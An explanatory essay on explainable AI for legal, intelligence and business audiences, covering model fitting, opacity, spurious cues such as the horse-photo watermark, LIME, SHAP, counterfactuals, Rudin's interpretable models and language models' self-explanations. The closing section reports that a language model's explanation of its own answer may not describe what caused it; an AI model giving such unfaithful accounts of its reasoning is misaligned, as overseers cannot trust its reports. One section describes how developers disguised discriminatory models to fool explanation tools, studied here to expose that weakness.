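# Explaining machine-learning models to courts, intelligence analysts and clients, and what counts as an adequate explanation

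## What does a machine-learning model do, and why does no readable reason come with its output?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Developers collect past cases whose answers they already know, rather than writing out the rule that turns facts into an answer. A fitting procedure then searches for numbers that make a mathematical function reproduce the known answers. The resulting function is the model, and its output is whatever it returns for a single case, such as a credit score, a match between two faces, a label on a photograph or a page of text.

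Judges, juries, intelligence analysts, companies that buy a model or advice based on one, and the customers whom the model scores now have to act on machine-learning outputs and answer for what they do. Often the output is accurate but comes without a reason. The developers can print every number inside the model and may still be unable to say, in words an outsider could check, why it produced a particular output. Researchers call this opacity, and the field that tries to reduce it is explainable AI, or XAI. In this field, an explanation is an account of how or why a model produced an output.

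### How developers fit a model

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans. For each one the file holds four facts about the borrower (income, debts, missed payments, years of credit history) and the known answer: 1 if the borrower repaid, 0 if not. The simplest useful model multiplies each fact by a number called a weight, then adds up the results and a constant b:

total = w1 × income + w2 × debts + w3 × missed payments + w4 × years of history + b

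A further formula squeezes the total into a figure between 0 and 1, which the lender reads as the chance of repayment.

The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. The fitting procedure computes outputs for a batch of old loans and uses a formula called the loss to measure how far they are from the known answers. For each weight, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps with the next batch. In symbols, if f(x, w) is the output on facts x with weights w, and y is the known answer, the procedure looks for the w that makes the average of loss(f(x, w), y) over the old loans as small as possible. When the average stops falling, the developers freeze the weights and test the model on loans with known answers that they had kept out of the fitting. This step, called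 validation, measures how often the model is wrong and for whom.

The model then applies the same arithmetic once to a new applicant's facts and produces a number, such as 0.31. The lender chooses to refuse everyone below 0.5, and the fitting does not set that cutoff.

A neural network, the type of model behind most current systems for images and language, stacks this operation in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, applies a simple nonlinear function to it (a common one replaces any negative total with zero) and passes the result on. Small networks have thousands of weights and large ones many billions, but essentially the same loop sets the weights in both.

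### Why the fitted numbers are not reasons

A credit manager who writes a points table by hand and deducts 20 points for a missed payment can be asked to justify the 20. In machine learning, people choose which records to use, what counts as the right answer and what form the model takes, but they do not choose the weights. A developer asked why w3 came out at −0.83 can say only that this value, together with the other weights, made the loss small.

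The lack of a readable reason may not matter much in a model with four weights, since anyone can see that each missed payment lowers the total by the same amount for every applicant. That no longer holds in a network with nonlinear units. Suppose one unit subtracts years of history from missed payments and returns zero when the result is negative. An applicant with ten years of history and two missed payments gets a 0 from this unit, and a third missed payment changes nothing. An applicant with one year of history and two missed payments gets a 1, and a third missed payment makes it a 2. Even with one unit and two inputs, a missed payment has no single effect that holds for both applicants.

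Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, show with real data that a non-linear model can rely on different features for different inputs. A linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, used sepal width to identify the species of every iris, while a non-linear model used a different mix of sepal width and length for each flower. In a network that recognises ships, the wheelhouse mattered most in some photographs and the sails or the bow in others.

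The loss measures the distance between the model's outputs and the answers, with no term for relevance. A pattern in the records therefore lowers the loss just as well when it is an accident of how someone collected them.

### Right answers on the wrong grounds

This failure is usually named after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission of experts apparently vouched for him. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts the test that exposed him, which the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described in 1911. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. He had been picking up cues in the questioner's posture, which no one could have told from his correct answers alone.

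The best-known machine case also concerns horses. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a deep neural network with an older design, called a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs that researchers used as a shared test. The network scored far better overall, averaging 72.12% against 59.99% across twenty kinds of object, but on horses the two nearly tied, at 81.60% and 80.45%. They then computed heatmaps, a form of feature attribution, which gives each input (here each pixel) a share of the credit for an output. For a photograph of a horse, the network's heatmap put the credit on the animal, while the Fisher vector classifier's put almost all of it on the bottom left corner, which had a copyright tag.

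The tag got into the dataset by accident. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a program had gathered the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a watermark. The organisers and contestants missed it for many years. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in a set of 9,963 images. They also tested the heatmaps by experiment. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" output but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse".

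Since most horse pictures had no tag, the tag cannot account for the whole score. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heatmaps into clusters, they found that the classifier also used horse and rider together, and wooden hurdles. The network relied on an irrelevant cue too. It recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that the software had added at the borders to make the pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. People had checked the heatmaps for all twenty kinds of object by hand and missed this.

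The husky and wolf classifier is a different sort of evidence because researchers deliberately gave it a flaw. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, describes how they picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier's output was "wolf" wherever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. To test whether people would notice, the researchers showed ten outputs, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw explanations of the same outputs, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is decent evidence that an explanation can help a trained reader catch a bad model, but it doesn't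 show how often models develop such flaws by themselves.

A less famous experiment in the same paper is more useful for that purpose. The researchers fitted a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in an old archive of online discussions. It scored 94.0% on held-back posts from the archive but 57.3% on a fresh collection of web pages on the same two subjects, where guessing would have scored 50%. The archive contained clues, such as authors' names and message headers, that were useless outside it. A second version, fitted after the researchers had removed many of these clues, scored 88.6% on the archive and 69.0% on the fresh pages, so anyone choosing by accuracy on the archive would have picked the version that did worse on the fresh pages.

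Lawyers have read a slightly garbled version of the wolf case. The law professors Jurs and DeVito (2024) describe it alongside the horse case in *Machines Like Me*, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the US federal rules on evidence, reprinted the passage in its papers for a May 2026 meeting. This version puts the snow behind the huskies instead of the wolves and omits that the researchers built the classifier to fail. The horse case is enough to support the professors' point, but a judge who believes the researchers discovered the wolf classifier's flaw will think accidents of this kind are better documented than they are.

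### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why a person may be unable to understand a model. Each needs a different remedy, and people who demand "transparency" often have only one of the three reasons in mind.

The simplest obstacle to explaining a model's output is secrecy. A company or state agency may keep its code and data to itself to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. Disclosing them to the public, or to an examiner bound to confidentiality, removes this obstacle. Software that interprets mixed DNA samples is one example. DeVito and Jurs (2025), in *Scientific Models and Computer Tiers*, found only one case in which a US court had compelled the maker to hand over the source code.

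A person may also have the code but not know how to read it. More disclosure would not help a defendant in that position, but training or an expert working for the defence would.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the model itself, which stays opaque even when it is fully disclosed to a skilled reader. Her example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would describe a 9 as a loop and a stroke, but the network does not divide the task into parts like those, and its weights correspond to nothing a person would name. Burrell attributes this to a mismatch between optimisation over a great many inputs at once and the way people reason. Only better science could solve the problem, through either methods that translate a model's workings into readable terms or interpretable models (ones simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation) that give up little accuracy.

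The copyright tag shows the difference. The pictures were public and the contestants were specialists, so neither secrecy nor lack of training kept people from noticing the tag. It came to light when Bach and colleagues had a method that highlighted the corner of the picture.

### Equally accurate models, different grounds

Understanding a model perfectly would still leave a problem, because many other models would usually have done as well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. As *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes Breiman's problem, it is unclear which model to interpret when many fit the data well. Breiman suggested combining the good models into one, but the 2018 paper points out that there may be many equally good combinations too.

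Suppose that, in the lender's records, borrowers with heavy debts have nearly always missed payments as well. A model that relies mostly on debts will then make almost the same predictions, and almost the same mistakes, as one that relies mostly on missed payments. If both models reject an applicant, the true reason is her debts for the first model and her missed payments for the second, and the records provide no basis for preferring one explanation over the other.

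Developers can get this result without changing the design. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets and varied one source of chance at a time: the random starting weights, the order of the examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Among the networks whose accuracy was close to the best, some gave different outputs for the same input, and others gave the same output while attribution methods credited different parts of the input for it. On data in tables, varying the starting weights generally produced the least agreement about which parts mattered most; on images, the sources of chance differed less in their effect. Attribution methods do not establish what causes what inside a network, so Apicella and colleagues claim only that the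 credited evidence differs. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, also reports conflicting attributions from other studies.

When two equally accurate yes-or-no models disagree about a group of people, each model is wrong about half of that group. Suppose the models are equally accurate on 1,000 test applicants and disagree about 100 of them. They make identical mistakes on the other 900, so they must also make equally many mistakes on the 100. Exactly one model is wrong about each of those 100 applicants, so each model is wrong about 50 of them and is no more accurate on this group than a coin toss, however accurate it is on the full 1,000.

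*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that this kind of disagreement sets a minimum for the probability that a decision is open to challenge, unless the lender has good reason to think its chosen model is superior. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) considers an applicant whom one model refuses and an equally accurate one would approve. It describes her situation as a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase from Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022). The phrase seems right, because an explanation can be entirely true of the model that refused her without explaining why the lender used that model.

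### Explanation, justification and validation

DeVito and Jurs open their article with an imaginary expert witness in a criminal trial. The defence asks what steps led to the expert's opinion and which factors mattered most, but the expert cannot say. Asked why they think the opinion is correct, the expert cites their training and says nobody has ever found their work to be wrong.

The questions about steps and factors are requests for an explanation. The last question is a request for a justification, an account of why it is right to believe the opinion or act on it. The expert replies with a track record, which would amount to validation if somebody had tested the expert on cases with known answers. As it stands, a witness whom nobody had ever checked could say the same thing. DeVito and Jurs expect any judge who screens experts for reliability to exclude this expert.

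Explanation, justification and validation are easy to confuse. "There is a copyright tag in the corner" correctly explains the output "horse" but gives no reason to believe it. Validation can support a justification without explaining the output, and people disagree about whether it can ever be enough. Its results also apply only to cases like those tested, as the drop in accuracy from 94.0% to 57.3% on the religion pages shows.

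### What each audience has to do, and three tests

A judge has to rule on whether a model's output is admissible, and the judge or a jury then has to decide how far to rely on it, ideally after the other side has had a fair chance to challenge it. An intelligence analyst has to defend an assessment to the officials who will act on it, explaining what it is based on and how confident they should be in it. A client who commissions or relies on a model has to decide whether to use it, and a customer scored by the model has to find out whether there is a mistake worth contesting.

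These jobs require different explanations, and clients do not always choose the most accurate model. Nautilus reports that Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist, offered an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate model made of rules he could describe in simple terms. The company chose the rules, even though it had plenty of mathematicians and every percentage point mattered to it.

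Jurs and DeVito propose three tests for explanations given in court, as part of a wider argument about when judges should admit machine-learning evidence. An explanation must "reasonably represent what the system did to produce the output" (fidelity), the person who receives it must be able to understand it (understandability), and it must have enough detail to justify the output for the inquiry at hand (sufficiency). They treat transparency, meaning access to the algorithms and the data, separately, with its own requirements.

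A single explanation may be unable to pass all three. The most faithful account of a network's output is the full list of its multiplications, which nobody can understand, and every step towards readability leaves something out. The philosopher John Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that explanations in this field are often readable without a fuller, faithful account underneath. Many people consider that a failing, but Zerilli thinks it is broadly the right approach. A user study by Xuan (2023) gives some reason for worry, because people were more likely to misinterpret the explanations they found highly comprehensible. They were overconfident when they did so, and read in information that the explanations had not given.

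Fidelity can also work against sufficiency. Anyone can understand the faithful account of the horse detector, but it fails to justify the output precisely because it is faithful. A false account that mentioned hooves and a mane would sound much more convincing. A party who wants a court to accept an output therefore has a motive to prefer the more convincing explanation, and a listener who judges only by understandability and apparent sufficiency cannot tell whether that explanation is faithful.

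An explanation that satisfies one branch of law may fall short in another. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) examined several fields of European and German law, including fiduciary duties, data protection and product liability. It found that each field needed different properties from an explanation. Current methods did not fully meet any field's needs, and fidelity was among their weakest points.

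## What do the usual explanation methods show, and how true are they to the model?

Most explanation methods leave the model as it is and build a separate account of its output afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are the usual examples. All three can work on a model whose internals are secret, because they only require running it on chosen inputs and recording the outputs. The other approach is to use an interpretable model from the start.

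A toy credit model, small enough to check by hand, shows how the methods differ. It takes two facts about an applicant and returns the risk of default:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income | 10% | 20% |
| Low income | 20% | 60% |

The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 30%. The model gives an applicant with a low income and a missed payment a risk of 60%, and she wants to know why she was refused. Either fact alone adds 10 points to the risk, but together they add 50. The methods differ mainly in how they handle the extra 30 points that come from the combination.

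### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* introduced LIME, which explains a single output by fitting a simple model to the original model's outputs on similar cases. LIME first splits the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text, patches of a photograph or the facts in a loan file. It then makes thousands of variants by switching off random selections of these parts, and runs the model being explained on each one. Finally, it fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variants that closely resemble the original case, and limits the linear model to a handful of parts. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

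In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises the sum, over all variants z, of

π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the model under study. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²). D is the distance between the variant and the original case, and σ, which the user chooses, controls how fast the weight falls as the distance grows.

Suppose LIME runs the credit model equally often on all four combinations of facts. With a σ that halves the weight for every fact changed, the fitted model gives low income and the missed payment 30 points each. A very large σ weights all four combinations equally and gives 25 points each, while a very small σ gives nearly 40 each. Nothing in the credit model determines which σ is right. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes further uncertainty that comes from fitting the explanation.

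"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two limits of the method. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, so no list of patches can explain it. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no linear summary will be faithful there.

"Why Should I Trust You?": Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier, the paper that introduced LIME, reports a test of the method's fidelity on classifiers that sorted book and DVD reviews into positive and negative. Two of them used at most ten words per review, so the words that mattered were known, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. That is a good result, but it comes from models that people could already read. Large networks have no such list of known words to check an explanation against.

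### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its inputs, and called the method SHAP. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any selection of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The sum runs over all such selections. v(S) is the model's expected output when it has only the inputs in S, so the right-hand bracket is the change from adding i. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The Shapley value of i is therefore the average change in expected output from adding i, taken over every order in which the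 inputs could be added.

With two inputs, there are only two orders. An applicant with neither problem has a 10% risk. If low income is added first, the risk rises to 20%, and the missed payment then raises it to 60%, so income gets 10 points and the missed payment gets 40. If the missed payment is added first, it gets 10 points and income gets 40. Each input therefore averages 25 points, and the two averages add up to the 50-point rise from 10% to 60%.

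Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each input one additive share, only this formula has all three of the following properties. The shares add up to the output, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs. The proof is sound and has given SHAP a good deal of authority. But the shares are unique only after someone has decided how to calculate the model's expected output when an input is absent.

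Most models cannot run with a blank input, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a set of reference cases and averages the outputs. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

The choice of reference cases matters even more. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with people who have a low income and no missed payment, whose risk is 20%. Her income matches theirs, so income gets 0 points and the missed payment gets all 40. If half the reference set is instead people with neither problem, income gets 12.5 points and the missed payment 32.5. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with two groups of people, where changing only the reference set moves almost all the credit from one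 input to the other.

A more direct approach removes one fact at a time, without averaging. Without the missed payment, her risk would fall 40 points to 20%, and with a normal income it would also be 20%, so this approach credits each fact with 40 points. The total of 80 exceeds the 50-point gap because both credits include the extra 30 points that the facts produce together.

### Counterfactual explanations

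A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that rejected an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them if they had earned £45,000. They wanted explanations that people could act on without understanding the model.

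Finding a counterfactual resembles training in reverse. The weights stay fixed, and a search procedure adjusts the input instead. It looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real input, y′ is the output the person wants and d measures how far x′ is from x. The procedure raises λ until the output comes close enough to y′.

The choice of distance measure d can determine whether the advice makes sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, undergraduate grade average and entrance exam score. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, they looked for the smallest change that would bring the prediction up to the average. Unscaled squared distance produced an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. When they scaled each difference by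 how much that input normally varies, they got a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

The same experiment exposed racial bias in the network, because the counterfactuals for Black students included changing their race to white. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. It identifies one way to get a different output, and there may be others.

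The refused applicant has two such routes. The lender would have accepted her if she had either no missed payment or a normal income. Anyone who can run the model can confirm either statement with a single run, which is an advantage over an attribution. But it is difficult to choose which counterfactual to tell her. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 facts about each.

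The credit model has now produced five answers to one question:

| Method | Low income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with an applicant with neither problem | 25 points | 25 points |
| LIME, with the weight halving for each fact changed | 30 points | 30 points |
| Removing one fact at a time | 40 points | 40 points |
| Shapley values, compared with applicants with low income only | 0 points | 40 points |
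| Counterfactual | Removing it reverses the refusal | Removing it reverses the refusal |

All five are correct. A lender could truthfully report that income contributed nothing when the applicant is compared with other low-income applicants, even though a normal income would have got her the loan. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for an output. The four risks in the credit model are definite, but there is no single right way to reduce them to one number per input.

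### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several explanation methods to the same output, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most, their order of importance or the direction of their effect. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

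The researchers then measured disagreement across four datasets and eight models. They compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast a model's output changes when an input changes slightly. One dataset held seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants and came from COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For a neural network trained on this dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants.

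Some of their measures are less reassuring than they look. One counts the inputs that two methods' top-five lists share, but any two lists of five drawn from seven inputs must share at least three.

On news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the same large patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods, which worked on single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

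Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it had come out, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky, because someone who did so with the horse photographs would have rejected the heatmap that showed the model was using the copyright tag.

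The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to settle disagreements. It is based on 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no method and two would have tried to measure fidelity.

The study shows that the choice of method changes the explanation, but it does not show how often the explanations were wrong. Some of the disagreement must be harmless, as in the credit example, where 25 and 40 are both right because they answer different questions. The researchers had no known correct answers to compare against, so they could not separate harmless disagreement from error.

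*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more, and letting developers choose how much disagreement to accept. This would spare developers some confusion, but agreement is a poor substitute for fidelity because two methods can agree and both mislead. The proposal also doesn't settle how to choose between equally accurate models that rely on different inputs.

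### What an attribution cannot reveal

People usually want an attribution because it might help answer another question. An applicant wants to know whether paying off a debt would lower her risk, and a developer whether the model reacts to a watermark at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether attributions can answer such questions in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022).

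Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, the method scores each input from that input's function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a reference case to the case in question.

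A model with a single input shows the problem with completeness. Suppose the model uses only an applicant's debts, and her risk is 40% against an average of 15% in the reference group. Completeness forces the attribution for debts to be 25 points, whether another £1,000 of debt would raise her risk to 45% or lower it to 35%. She wanted to know how changing her debts would affect her risk, but the attribution only measures how far her risk is from the group's average.

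Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the difficulty remains when a model has more inputs. If the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, some model has both. This is possible because one can change a model's outputs among the reference cases, far from the applicant, until the attribution reaches the chosen value. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways to a change in her debts and still have identical attributions.

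The result uses two terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of a right answer when the model has the behaviour in question, and specificity is the guaranteed chance when it does not. For any test that uses only the attribution, specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity, which a coin toss also achieves.

This is a worst-case result, so some SHAP values may still be useful, but nobody can rely on one for these questions without knowing more about the model. The methods might still work better on real networks than in the worst case, so the researchers tested ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple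 gradients did much better than guessing on some of the table datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The data scientists who chose a method for its theory may therefore have used a poor criterion, since the two methods with the most elegant guarantees did worst on some of these tasks. The guarantees hold, but they are about how the shares add up, which is not what an applicant needs to know.

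Despite the theorem, the methods do recover the right answers for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. Otherwise, one can run the model many times and see how its output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether 5% changes to ten inputs move the output by more than 1%. Such a test never gives a false alarm and catches over 90% of sensitive models, provided the output does not change too steeply. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so it is easy to check a ten-pixel watermark this way but not a whole photograph.

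*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions, which score each input separately, fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed. In the credit model, if low income gets 10 points, the missed payment gets 10 and the two together get 30, the applicant can reconstruct all four risks. But 20 inputs have more than a million possible groups, so someone still has to decide which ones to report.

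### When the explainer has something to hide

The failures described so far can happen without bad intent. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, studied how a developer could deceive people deliberately. They started with openly discriminatory models. The models for 6,172 COMPAS defendants and 1,994 US communities used only race, and the model for the German Credit data used only gender. They then built disguised versions, designed to give the same outputs for real cases while LIME or SHAP explanations pointed to something harmless. This can work because both methods rely partly on the model's outputs for artificial cases.

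The disguise worked best against LIME. A harmless input replaced race as the most important one for every test case in the COMPAS and communities data, and replaced gender for 91% of the German applicants. The disguised models gave exactly the same outputs as the discriminatory ones. In one COMPAS example, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.

SHAP was harder to fool. The disguise removed race from first place in all the communities cases and 84% of the COMPAS cases, and gender in 85% of the German cases. With two harmless inputs instead of one, the figures fell to 71% for communities and 67% for COMPAS. The disguised models also matched the discriminatory originals less often, on 75% to 91% of cases depending on the dataset, so the developer would have had to give up some of the discrimination to hide the rest.

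Researchers are still working on defences against these attacks. *SHLIME* (2025) addresses the problem, using the original COMPAS results as a reference. Until a defence is shown to work against attackers who know about it, a clean LIME or SHAP report from the company that built the model is weak evidence that the model does not discriminate.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a company can get a favourable explanation simply by choosing how to produce it. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging or scientific research, from adversarial ones, such as a bank facing an applicant who may contest its refusal. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference cases and the exact model. Even if each choice is defensible on its own and the code has no faults for an outsider to find, the bank can still arrive at the explanation that suits it best.

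In their experiments on a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of predictions, but the two models' SHAP explanations could differ even where their predictions agreed. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same classifier trained on random labels.

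To check that the bank's explanation matches its model, an independent examiner has to be able to run the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanation and test the model directly, for example by comparing outcomes across groups. Wachter and colleagues, who are much more supportive of explanations, agree that large-scale statistics are probably better for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

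The argument is strong for audits but weaker for individual applicants. A refused applicant cannot run thousands of tests, and a counterfactual gives her something definite that a regulator could check. A rule that fixed the method and the reference group in advance would also take some choices away from the bank, though the bank would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are useful where everyone wants the same thing. The copyright tag is such a case, because the people who found it had no reason to hide it.

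### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks post-hoc explanation is the wrong project for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants developers to use models that people can read. One of her examples predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, and this is the entire model:

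- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A person could have written these rules, but a program called CORELS found them in data from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list that minimises

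(share of past cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. An interpretable model can also be a points table. In another of Rudin's examples, a person released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance offence, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and a total of two points corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years.

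Her main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they can't be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be a readable copy of it, and nobody would need the original. So any explanation that people do need must be wrong somewhere, and they usually can't tell where. This argument works well against LIME, which imitates the model with a simpler one. It is less convincing against a counterfactual, which can be exactly true but leaves a lot out.

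An imitation can also match the outputs while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A model that includes race could reproduce the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never used it.

She also has practical objections to COMPAS. It leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. It requires more than 130 entries for each defendant, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. With a three-rule list, anyone can check the few entries against the record in a minute.

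These problems matter more because readable models don't make many more mistakes. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for tabular data with meaningful columns. The three rules and COMPAS have similar error rates on the Broward County data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Her team gained far more by reading the results, fixing faults in the data and starting again than by changing algorithms.

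The COMPAS comparison shows that three public rules can do at least as well as a secret score, but it doesn't show how those rules would compare with a well-built neural network. Rudin herself says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

Krishna and colleagues provide a more direct comparison as a by-product of their study, because they had to train several models to explain. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the lender's model with four weights, was right 84% of the time. A neural network did equally well, and two models that combine many decision trees did slightly worse. On German Credit, logistic regression scored 74%, against 70% for the network and 75% for the best model. The German test had only 200 applicants, so one percentage point is two people. Neither dataset is large, and the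 COMPAS models predicted the COMPAS risk category, not actual reoffending. Even so, the results support Rudin's argument, and they come from researchers who were not trying to prove it.

Rudin's case is strongest for loans, bail and parole, where the data usually come in tables. Her critics have a better case with other kinds of data. Lundberg and Lee observe that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision. She believes developers can make those networks somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy, but they would still be harder to interpret than a list anyone can follow by hand. No points table exists that could replace a language model.

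Readable models also take more work, since finding a short, accurate one is a hard computational problem and many organisations have nobody trained to do it. Rudin thinks the effort is worth it when the alternative is a flawed decision about someone's liberty. She is less optimistic about companies' incentives to build such models, because a company cannot easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This seems easier to defend, because it would produce the evidence on accuracy that both sides lack.

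Being able to read a model does not make its outputs justified. The three-rule list predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. That explanation is faithful and easy to understand, but many judges would still find it an unacceptable reason to keep someone in jail. However, a defence lawyer can see the rule and challenge it, which would be impossible with a secret score built from 130 entries.

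## Can a language model tell us why it gave an answer?

A credit model returns a number, so somebody has to build the explanation separately. Users can ask a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, to explain its own answer in prose. The explanation is usually fluent and sensible, but it is another output of the same model and may not describe what caused the answer, so it needs as much checking as the answer itself.

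### How a model produces its reasons

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. If x is the question, the software draws the answer a from the distribution P(a | x). When the user asks why, the software draws the explanation e from P(e | x, a, "why?") in the same way, using the same model weights.

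The second step does not require e to describe the calculation that produced a. Some internal numbers from the first step remain available in the second, so a faithful explanation is possible, but ordinary training does not check for one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the inside of one of Anthropic's Claude models. They attribute the gap between a model's explanations and its calculations to two separate kinds of learning. The model learns to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, but it learns to get answers right through whatever weights work.

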